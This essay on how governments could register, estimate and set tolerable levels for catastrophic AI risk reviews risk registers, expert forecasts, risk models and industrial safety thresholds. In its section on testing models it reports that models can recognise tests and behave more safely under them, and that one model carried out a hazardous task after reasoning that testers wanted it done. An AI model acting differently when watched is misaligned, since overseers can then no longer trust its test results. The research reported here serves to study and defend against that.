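A national register mixes events of very different sizes, from a rail accident to a nuclear exchange. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) tries to identify the few that could grow into a global catastrophe, which it defines as the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population or a change in humanity's future course. For comparison, COVID-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population. UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, carried out the study jointly with the International Science Council and several research institutes.

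The team started from a list of 302 hazards compiled by UNDRR and the Science Council, which includes 88 biological hazards and 53 technological ones but only eight societal ones. The team surveyed specialists in each type of hazard and used 254 of the responses. It then ranked the hazards by how far the respondents agreed that they could escalate. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict said it could. Respondents were almost evenly split on flash floods, with 38 saying yes and 39 saying no.

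The ten hazards with the highest agreement were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter
- radiation agents
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

The respondents also named two dangers missing from the original list, climate change and AI. The study treats both as drivers, meaning processes that create or worsen other hazards. AI, for example, could speed up a military crisis or help someone engineer a pathogen. The study also describes AI as an existential risk in itself. UNDRR and the Science Council were already updating their list, and the team suggested that they use these findings.

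The ranking is weaker evidence than readers might assume from the figure of 254. Each hazard was scored only by the people who gave a view on it, and the team excluded a hazard only if fewer than five did. A hazard to which all five respondents said yes would therefore rank above one to which 38 of 40 did. The presence of algal blooms also raises doubts, because the study describes dead fish, poisoned seafood and losses to fish farms, which are serious, but doesn't explain how they could lead to the death of a tenth of humanity. The omission of AI is a more reliable finding, since anyone can check the list.

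The study then looks for features that these hazards share and matches each with a weakness in governance, illustrated by a smaller disaster.

| Characteristic of the hazard | Governance challenge | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grows exponentially and spreads itself | Inadequate preparedness | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–16 |
| Global in scope | Limited geographical reach | COVID-19 |
| Severe, rapid cascades across sectors and regions | Ineffective coordination | Fukushima, 2011 |
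| Irreversible shifts in society and the economy | Systemic rigidity | Financial crisis, 2007–08 |
| Bypasses response and recovery capacity | Overwhelmed capacities | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Erodes trust and cooperation | Fragile cooperation | Cold War |
| Uncertain and complex | Managing uncertainty | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Shared ownership between governments | Shared responsibility | European migrant crisis, 2015–16 |
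| Technological origins | Mismatch of pace | H5N1 bird flu research, 2011 |
| New, and a product of development | Lack of anticipation | Chernobyl, 1986 |

The bird flu case is probably the closest parallel to frontier AI. Two research groups independently made strains of the H5N1 virus that spread more easily among mammals. The argument over how to govern such work began after they had done it.

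Stauffer and colleagues hope that planning around these features can prepare governments for hazards that nobody has predicted. That would be useful for AI, because people who disagree about the exact scenario could still agree that an AI crisis would cross borders and move fast. But the features are so general that someone could argue social media has most of them. The table works better for checking existing plans than for deciding which dangers to list.

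### What happens to a warning

Governments look for new risks through horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change in research, data, news and expert opinion. Israel's health ministry, for example, has a unit that watches health data from around the world for signs of new infectious diseases. An equivalent for AI risks would depend on the test results and incident records that developers hold.

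The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* compares how four countries handle the whole process. It uses a maturity model, a scale for judging how developed an organisation's practices are, with seven steps: identify new risks, assess them and share the information, check for gaps in readiness, make recommendations, run exercises, write adaptable plans, and carry out the recommendations. Each step has five levels, from "nascent", where a country merely reacts, to "pioneering", where it keeps improving and works closely with other countries and outside groups.

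| Country | Who looks for new risks | What makes anyone act on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | Specialised units in several ministries, with a national authority that combines their findings | The cabinet approves the assessment, which legally binds all ministries |
| Korea | A dedicated centre, with an expert committee that meets twice a year | Follow-up messages to agencies every six months, with no duty to comply |
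| Ireland | Two departments, one with a yearly assessment and the other with one every three years | Each risk has a lead department, but nobody can audit whether it acts |
| United States | Separate parts of the Department of Homeland Security, each with its own methods | The attention of senior leaders |

The four countries differ more in what happens after a warning than in their ability to produce one. Ireland consults the public, universities and business, and the OECD finds its identification of risks robust, but Ireland has held no regular exercises for emerging risks. The American department has piloted structured assessments of emerging risks with RAND, the research organisation. But no single office there is responsible for comprehensive risk assessment, and no direct process connects an assessment to the budget, so a good report on AI could go unread until a senior official took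 an interest.

Korea created its centre after the Itaewon tragedy of 2022, a deadly crowd crush in Seoul. The centre's follow-up messages have guided some changes in regulation, even though agencies may ignore its requests. Israel reaches the "leading" level or higher on most steps but still has trouble turning recommendations into matching budgets and plans.

These ratings show which procedures exist, but not that the procedures caught a danger in time. The OECD presents the model as a starting point for analysis. It relied on documents, a questionnaire and interviews with government officials, who have some reason to describe their own systems favorably. The cases are better evidence of gaps than of success, because officials had little reason to invent gaps.

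An OECD expert group has also looked for future risks from AI specifically. It reviewed about 250 sources, found 36 possible risks, and narrowed them to ten by surveying its members on how important each risk was and how much anyone could do about it. The ten include AI-assisted cyber attacks, systems whose objectives do not match human values, and institutions that cannot keep up with AI. The group ran the survey in August and September 2023, and the OECD published the result in November 2024. That fourteen-month delay is tolerable for a list of broad concerns but too long for a warning about a particular model.

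### How a register can miss a catastrophe

A short window hides dangers that are unlikely in any given year but likely enough over a lifetime. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of a very large volcanic eruption (magnitude 7 or more) at one in six per century. If that chance is constant, the chance over five years is

1 − (5/6)^(5/100) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 per cent, which would score 2 out of 5 on the British scale. The score is correct for that window, but it will be the same in every edition, so planners never see a reason to start work that takes twenty years. AI is harder still because its risk may be rising, so the danger could look remote until the lead time for a response had already run out. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, as Breached.company summarises it, the harmful effects of AI rank 30th among risks in the short term and fifth in the long term. A list restricted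 to the short term would probably leave them out.

A short window can suit a fast-moving technology if officials revise their estimates often and can respond quickly. The British government now updates its assessments as evidence comes in, rather than all at once. It isn't obvious, however, which window would apply to an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. Nobody intends the harm, which suggests the five-year window for accidents. But the government uses a two-year window for terrorist threats because they can change quickly, and the danger from such a system could change just as quickly.

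Capping scenarios to leave out highly unlikely extremes keeps planning manageable and avoids spending money on disasters that no emergency service could handle, but it also causes planners to overlook the worst outcomes. The impact scale makes this worse because it stops at 5, so an event that killed a hundred thousand people would presumably get the same score as one that killed half the country. A scenario of about the right size can still mislead planners if it describes the wrong kind of event. Before COVID-19, the British pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza, and the government has since widened its approach to cover all five routes of transmission. Planners may repeat that mistake if they represent AI only by a faster cyber attack.

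Treating AI as a slow trend fits only some of its risks. Job losses and a decline in public trust would be gradual, but a biological attack planned with AI would be sudden, and an escape from human control might be too. A government can cover both kinds of risk, as Britain does for climate change. It lists climate change as a chronic risk and gives heatwaves, floods and wildfires each an acute entry and an owner. It also has acute entries that correspond to AI's cyber risks and, less directly, its biological risks, but none for loss of control. The government plans to publish its next analysis of chronic risks before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029.

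Finally, a warning may reach the right office and get no answer. Ireland's lead departments and Korea's voluntary follow-ups both allow this. It is hard to detect from outside, because an office that considered and rejected a warning looks the same as one that never read it.

### A short list, an owner and a duty to answer

One fix is a separate list for catastrophic risks, with a longer window and no cap on the scenarios. The objection is that lists of speculative dangers dilute attention, and the UK register is already long. According to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, the risk matrix grew from 38 risks in 2020 to 63 in 2023, when the register described 89 risks over 192 pages. Assessing the risks also takes work, and the UK Government used 25,000 pieces of data for the full assessment it finished in 2022. If officials add every danger somebody can imagine, the experts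 who should be studying floods and power cuts will spend their time on scenarios that may be impossible, and local responders may stop taking the register seriously.

This objection has already influenced the British system. In 2023 the government took chronic risks out of the register to make it more usable for emergency planners. That was reasonable, but AI ended up in a document where risks have no scores or owners. A separate list of catastrophic risks could easily end up without them too.

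The objection is strongest against long lists, and a list of catastrophic risks can be short. Stauffer and colleagues selected ten hazards and two drivers from more than 300, and they argue that preparing for the worst few also builds resilience to ordinary disasters. This is plausible for hospitals and power grids but less so for controls on AI models. To keep the list short, officials could require each entry to have a described path from cause to catastrophe and at least one observable sign. Algal blooms would probably not meet the first requirement. Loss of control over AI would meet both, since the path has been described, though experts disagree about how likely it is, and an observable sign could be a model evading oversight in a developer's tests. Officials should also remove an entry if several reviews find nothing to support it.

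DSIT already has loss-of-control scenarios in its register and is the natural candidate to own the risk in Britain. But Jarvis said in the same answer that the government also wants AI to deliver growth, so DSIT could have a double role like that of the agriculture ministry during the BSE epidemic. The Cabinet Office would have less of a conflict, though it would probably depend on DSIT for technical advice. It could own the risk while DSIT supplied the evidence, provided that DSIT's assessors could also report directly to Parliament.

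A modest duty to respond would require the owner to reply to a formal warning in writing within, say, 30 days, stating what it will do or why it will do nothing. A parliamentary committee would get a copy, in confidence if necessary. The owner would not have to act on a false alarm. Replying would take some staff time, and officials might learn to send empty replies, but the committee could at least question those replies. The British government already makes an annual statement to Parliament on resilience, which could list unanswered warnings.

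## Estimating a risk that has no record of past events

If Britain gave loss of control over AI its own entry on the risk register, the risk's owner would have to fill in a likelihood score. For floods and rail accidents, officials can start from how often these events have happened. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, but this is weaker evidence of a low likelihood than it seems.

### What an absence of events shows

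Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p in every period, independently of the other periods. The chance of getting through n periods without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, a statistician looks for the value at which such a record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not happened in n years, the 95 per cent upper bound on its annual probability is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 years without the event, its annual probability could still be as high as 3 per cent, though it could also be zero.

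Companies have offered general-purpose chatbots to the public since late 2022, which gives a record of about four years. The approximation is poor for so few years, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53 per cent a year. Almost everyone believes the risk is lower, but they must base that belief on something other than this record. To justify the lowest score on the British scale (below 0.2 per cent in five years) from the record alone, officials would need about 1,500 five-year periods, or 7,500 years, without an event.

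Counting in smaller units doesn't help. A billion conversations without a catastrophe gives a bound of three in a billion on the risk per conversation. But if users hold another billion next year, that bound still allows for up to three catastrophes.

Even this weak bound requires the periods to be comparable. AI systems in 2026 work on their own for much longer than those of 2022, and more people have connected them to more things, so the early years are evidence about the early systems. If only the months since the latest model's release count as comparable, n, the number of comparable periods, may be one or two, and the bound gives almost no information. Extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so every surviving observer sees a record without an extinction, whatever the risk was.

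### Asking experts and forecasters

The quickest way to get a number is to ask people who have thought about the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually good record of predicting events. It asked for the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The institute described a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert gave these probabilities:

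| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2100 and by more than twelve for 2030. This comparison is probably more trustworthy than either row of estimates, because the same people gave both and any general tendency to guess high or low partly cancels out.

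To turn the table into one overall figure, a planner would also need a probability for each speed of progress. Experts disagree on these probabilities, and even asking for them is tricky. In the first report from this panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute asked members what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, but presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. It revised the report after readers pointed out that these are different quantities.

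Estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100 vary even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites about 3 per cent from the users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, and about 10 per cent from the philosopher Toby Ord. It also includes a scenario of 0.38 per cent to represent the superforecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that, among AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent and Yann LeCun puts it at practically zero.

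Some of the variation in estimates comes from differences in the questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. The average for "dangerous capabilities" was 21.5 per cent. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

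These figures are hard to reconcile with the other survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts placed about a quarter of that chance, roughly 16 per cent, before 2031. The Delphi panel therefore gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from one category of AI risk by 2030 than the other panel gave to a much smaller disaster from AI as a whole before 2031. The Delphi study's inclusion of intangible harms may partly explain the gap, as may its use of averages, which a few very worried people can pull upwards.

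Even with practical safeguards in place, the Delphi panel gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the outcomes are probably correlated, and they describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies. A planner can use the study to rank the risks but should be wary of the percentages.

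Past forecasts give some indication of whom to trust. In 2022, a tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underrate technology in general.

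Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-run risks, so the results don't show that the experts are right about catastrophe. But the 2026 panel thinks rapid progress raises the risk, so anyone who has underestimated the speed of AI progress has some reason to raise their estimate of the danger too.

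The tournament also gives a reason to prefer groups to famous individuals. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The group median was considerably more accurate than a typical member's forecast, although it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

More discussion may not narrow the range of estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side changed its view much. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read them, and a survey at one point in time cannot distinguish these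 explanations.

Waiting won't resolve disagreements about the risk soon, either. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance by 2050 and another gives it 5 per cent, reaching 2050 without a catastrophe is only about 1.04 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second (0.99/0.95).

### Modelling the steps to a harm

Analysts can also divide a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyber attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the same basic form:

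Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack. An attacker has to get into a network, then run malicious code there, then perhaps reach other machines. The model assigns each step a probability given that the previous one succeeded.

The team began with estimates for attackers who use little or no AI, based on case studies and threat reports. It then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of hacking tasks, to ask experts what each number in the model would become if attackers had an AI able to solve a given task. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each number. A computer drew values from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of total harm.

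Breaking the estimate into factors is useful because looking at only one can understate the rise in harm. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the harm rises about fivefold, to $51 million (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). An assessor who looked only at the success rate would see it rise only from 2 to 3 per cent. In the actual models, no single factor consistently accounted for the increase.

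In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the harm from seven of the nine attacks, most of all phishing, and reduced it for ransomware against large companies and for top-level espionage. The reductions are doubtful because the estimates of AI's effect came from a language model, which the team prompted to play five different security experts. The team used this method for every scenario except ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, for which human experts made the estimates. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each of nine people in each of two rounds. Where the simulated experts expected AI to help little or even get in the way, they also tended to give narrower ranges than the original ones, which removed some of the very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

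In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They defend publishing the numbers on the grounds that experts can then see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when one calls a risk "high" and another calls it "moderate".

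The risk of cybercrime is easier to estimate than the risk of losing control of AI, which has no baseline. Cybercrime happens every day, and victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. Even so, the data are poor, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and companies often conceal successful attacks.

One response is to use broad bands instead of precise figures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a scheme with six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, which estimates likelihood from a short chain:

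P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

This fits the biological case quite well but not loss of control, where nobody has to misuse anything. There, the middle term would have to become something like the probability that a system acts against its operators and gets past their safeguards. Another option is to leave the numbers out. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the route from hazard to harm for six AI risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, so that people can look for places to intervene.

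Causal models can overestimate or underestimate a risk. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a chain of five steps: an initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, the collapse of civilisation and the failure to recover. They point out that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole chain. For example, a test in which an AI system evades its monitors gives no information about whether survivors could rebuild. A model also leaves out any route to catastrophe that its builders did not think of, so a low total may mean either that the risk is low or that the model is missing some routes.

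### Testing the models themselves

Capability tests provide the most direct evidence, because assessors can observe what a system does. A model that completes a dangerous task has the capability, but one that fails may have it too, because someone with better instructions, better tools or more attempts might still succeed. The tests don't show how many people would want to use the capability, or how well the rest of society would cope.

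The same statistical bound applies to tests of a model's behaviour as to the historical record. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour is 0.3 per cent per run, which is compatible with up to 3,000 harmful acts in a million uses. Assessors can enlarge the sample by running more tests, which they can't do with history. But the tests have to resemble real use, and models can often distinguish tests from real use.

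Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were tests. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

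That result concerns what models can do when asked, and they may not consider whether they are being tested if no one asks. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and checked their written reasoning for unprompted suspicion of a test. In hazardous tasks where the reasoning was visible, this suspicion appeared in 19 per cent of single-reply tests and 6 per cent of tests in which the model controlled the robot step by step. Most cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of those where it did not. This is only a correlation, and awareness had no systematic effect on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusal might be the correct response in a simulated test, decided that the testers probably wanted the task done, and carried it out.

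*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment that gives better evidence of cause and effect. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they inserted reasoning about being tested. So at least some models behave better when they recognise a test, and their test results will make them look safer than they are.

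Assessors can't apply a standard correction for a model recognising a test, because the model might behave better than usual, hold back on a test of dangerous skills, or behave worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. They can, however, measure how recognisable a particular test is, as Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to do, and give less weight to a good result on a test that is easy to recognise.

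### Comparing policies across many futures

Even after using all these methods, a planner will have a wide range of estimates and no good reason to choose one number within it. Robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed, starts from the policies instead. Analysts list the available policies and a wide range of futures, work out how each policy would perform in each one, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then change the policies to fix the worst failures and repeat the comparison. In practice, a computer may generate thousands of futures, but three are enough to show how the method works.

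Bengio and colleagues consider slow, steady and fast AI progress all plausible up to 2030. Suppose a government is choosing between light rules, strict rules and adaptive rules that tighten as AI improves. The losses below are invented and combine the costs of regulation with the harm from AI. A policy's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss any policy could have achieved in the same future.

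| Policy | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light rules | 0 | 30 | 100 | 80 |
| Adaptive rules | 5 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Strict rules | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Light rules are ideal if progress is slow, but if it is fast they cost 100 when strict rules would have cost 20, a regret of 80. Strict rules have their largest regret, 20, when progress is slow and they turn out to be unnecessary. Adaptive rules are never more than 10 worse than the best choice, so they have the smallest maximum regret. (A government that wanted to minimise its worst loss, and did not care about regret, would choose strict rules, which never cost more than 20.)

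The comparison so far has used no probabilities. Now suppose the government believes that slow, steady and fast progress have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The expected losses are:

- Light rules: 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 30 + 0.02 × 100 = 4.4
- Adaptive rules: 0.90 × 5 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 30 = 5.9
- Strict rules: 20

Light rules have the lowest expected loss. But if the probabilities are 0.87, 0.08 and 0.05, adaptive rules are better, with an expected loss of 6.65 compared with 7.4 for light rules. A change of three percentage points, much smaller than the disagreement between experts, reverses the recommendation.

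If steady progress stays at 0.08, light rules are best when the chance of fast progress is below 4 per cent, strict rules are best when it is above about 58 per cent, and adaptive rules are best in between. Two advisers who put the chance at 10 and 50 per cent should therefore both choose adaptive rules. If they put it at 2 and 5 per cent, they would choose different rules, and the government would have to judge whether the chance is above or below 4 per cent. That is easier than estimating the exact probability, but still hard.

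### Invented numbers, missing futures and hidden judgements

Critics of this kind of calculation worry that a tiny, invented probability can justify anything if the loss is large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of spending. Someone who opposes restricting AI can then invent a one-in-a-million chance that restrictions will prevent a discovery that would have saved everyone.

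The table's result depends heavily on the assumed loss. If the loss from light rules under fast progress is 10,000 instead of 100, the probability of fast progress above which adaptive rules are better falls from 4 per cent to 0.03 per cent. None of the methods described here can establish whether a probability is above or below 0.03 per cent.

The criticism applies less to the published forecasts of AI catastrophe, since 1 or 5 per cent by 2050 is not a tiny probability. But those forecasts are only loosely based on evidence. It would be sensible to ignore any probability unless someone can describe how the harm would happen and offer evidence for some of the steps. Analysts should also check whether dividing the probability by ten would change their recommendation, and tell the minister if it would.

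Robust methods avoid the invented probabilities, but their results depend on which futures the analysts list. Suppose the analysts add a fourth future, in which AI improves too abruptly for adaptive rules to tighten in time, with losses of 200 for light rules, 150 for adaptive rules and 30 for strict ones. The largest regret for adaptive rules rises from 10 to 120, and strict rules now have the smallest maximum regret. Whoever decides whether that future is plausible enough to include has in effect decided the policy. That decision is also a rough judgement of probability, since nobody lists every future they can imagine. Inviting opponents of the favoured policy to add futures would help, provided that they too have to explain how each one could come about.

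Some researchers, such as Sienicki and Sienicki, decline to estimate the probability of extinction. They note that there is no agreed measure of AI's capability or of society's capacity to control it, so the gap between the two helps organise questions but does not yield a probability. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a government has to choose a policy, and its choice implies an estimate of the odds, which others can challenge only if it is written down. For example, under the table's original losses, with steady progress at 0.08, a minister who chooses light rules to minimise expected loss is acting as if the chance of fast progress is below 4 per cent.

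Precise figures mislead because people tend to remember the number and forget the warnings around it. An official filling in the entry on loss of control of AI could therefore give a range, name the groups whose estimates produced it, and state the probability at which the department's advice would change. A minister who rejected the advice would then have to say whether they disagreed about the probability or the losses.

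## Setting the level of acceptable risk

Suppose officials agreed that AI had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. They would still have to decide whether that was too high, which depends on what people gain by taking the risk, what it would cost to reduce it, and whether anyone could repair the damage. Safety regulators in older industries have faced this problem for decades, and some have published the numbers they use.

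### Three zones and a rule

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three zones. Risks in the top zone are unacceptable, and HSE rules out an activity that carries them, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Risks in the bottom zone are broadly acceptable, meaning that people treat similar ones as trivial in daily life. Between them is the tolerable zone. People put up with these risks to get something they want, such as a job or an electricity supply, on the understanding that somebody assesses the risks properly, reviews them periodically, and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

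HSE puts the line between broadly acceptable and tolerable risk at a one in a million chance of death per person per year. The upper limit of tolerable risk is one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. These are guidelines, and public concern can override them. For example, after four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government consulted the public and then made commercial providers of such activities obtain a licence, even though the historical risk of death was low.

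HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduces the ALARP test to two questions for the operator: what more could you do to reduce the risk, and why haven't you done it? An operator may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In 2008, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million, so a £5 million barrier that prevents one expected death costs about three times its benefit. Whether three times is too much depends on how high the risk is. HSE assumed a permissible ratio of cost to benefit of at least 1 throughout the tolerable zone and mentioned a suggested maximum of 10, but admitted it was unclear how the ratio should rise in between. On such a scale, the operator would probably have to build the barrier if the risk was near the upper limit and might be able to refuse if it was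 near the lower one.

Applying this to AI requires estimating the probability of a disaster, and experts on AI disagree about that by much more than a factor of ten. For example, a safeguard might cost £100 million a year and halve a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people. It would prevent 50 expected deaths a year, worth £82.5 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit would be 1.2 and the developer should adopt it. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the ratio would be 12 and the developer could refuse.

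HSE also expects every operator to follow authoritative good practice as a minimum, whatever the calculated risk. An AI regulator could likewise require all developers to use the safeguards that the most careful ones already have. However, most good practice in AI comes from the developers themselves, which makes it less authoritative. Still, regulators seem able to use ALARP without a long accident record. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* applies it to commercial launches, where an applicant with a risk in the tolerable zone has to show that doing more to reduce it would not be reasonably practicable.

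### Targets for reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses two main benchmarks for nuclear power. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, in each year of a reactor's operation, the chance of serious core damage should be below one in 10,000, and the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be below one in a million. A country with 100 reactors exactly at the first benchmark would expect core damage about once a century.

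The NRC staff use these benchmarks to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough, and operators have to comply with the regulations. In 1990 the commissioners decided that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. People still often mistake the benchmarks for legal limits. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan), for example, describes them as something operators have to demonstrate.

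The goals also took decades to set. In 1954 Congress told the regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the term. Nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of a reactor until 1975, and the final safety goals date from 1986, seven years after Three Mile Island. In the meantime, regulators made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection. An AI regulator without good probability estimates could start the same way.

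The nuclear goals form a hierarchy that starts with a general statement about safety, followed by numerical limits on the added risk of death for people near a plant, then the limit on large releases, then the limit on core damage. The NRC's advisory committee wanted each level to be consistent with the one above, but this proved difficult. In 1993 the staff concluded that, however they defined a "large release", a limit of one in a million would be far stricter than the health goals required, and they asked to stop looking for a definition.

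For large civil aircraft, the usual target is that any one catastrophic failure of a system should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers originally derived this target from the accident record. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. The engineers assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allotted each a hundredth of that risk, which gives one in a billion. The figure of 100 was a guess, and AI has no comparable accident record from which to derive a target.

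The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance on the regulation, and manufacturers may show compliance by other methods. Its exceptions are more useful for AI than its target. The regulation's probability requirements do not cover certain emergency evacuation equipment, because evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to determine the probabilities. For that equipment, the FAA accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations. A regulator that cannot calculate the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack could similarly specify which safeguards a model must have and how the developer must prove they work.

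### From a yearly probability to expected deaths

HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. For exactly 50 deaths, the expected number is

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year

or one death per century on average. A site that killed one person every hundred years would have the same expected toll, though the public would probably react very differently to a single accident with 50 victims. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed giving large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. HSE's later guidance for chemical sites cited research that questioned such weighting and preferred the plain expected number.

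If officials capped expected deaths at 0.01 a year for disasters of any size, an event that killed a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, would be tolerable only at a frequency below about one in 80 billion a year. No test or survey could confirm a risk that low. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam, so this result mainly shows that the method has been applied too far beyond its intended use.

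The limit for individuals is easier to apply. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance, if AI progress is rapid, of an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Spread evenly over about 24 years, that is roughly 0.2 per cent a year. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's yearly risk of death is at least

0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002

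or one in 5,000, which is twice HSE's limit for the public. The same expert's figure for slow progress, 1 per cent by 2050, gives about one in 24,000, well inside the tolerable zone. For the risk to be broadly acceptable, the chance of such a catastrophe would have to be below one in 100,000 a year.

These results are only as reliable as the forecasts. But a government that applied its own industrial standards to the experts' figures would have to treat AI as at best a risk to reduce as far as practicable, and at worst one to prohibit in its current form.

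### Precaution, costs and irreversible losses

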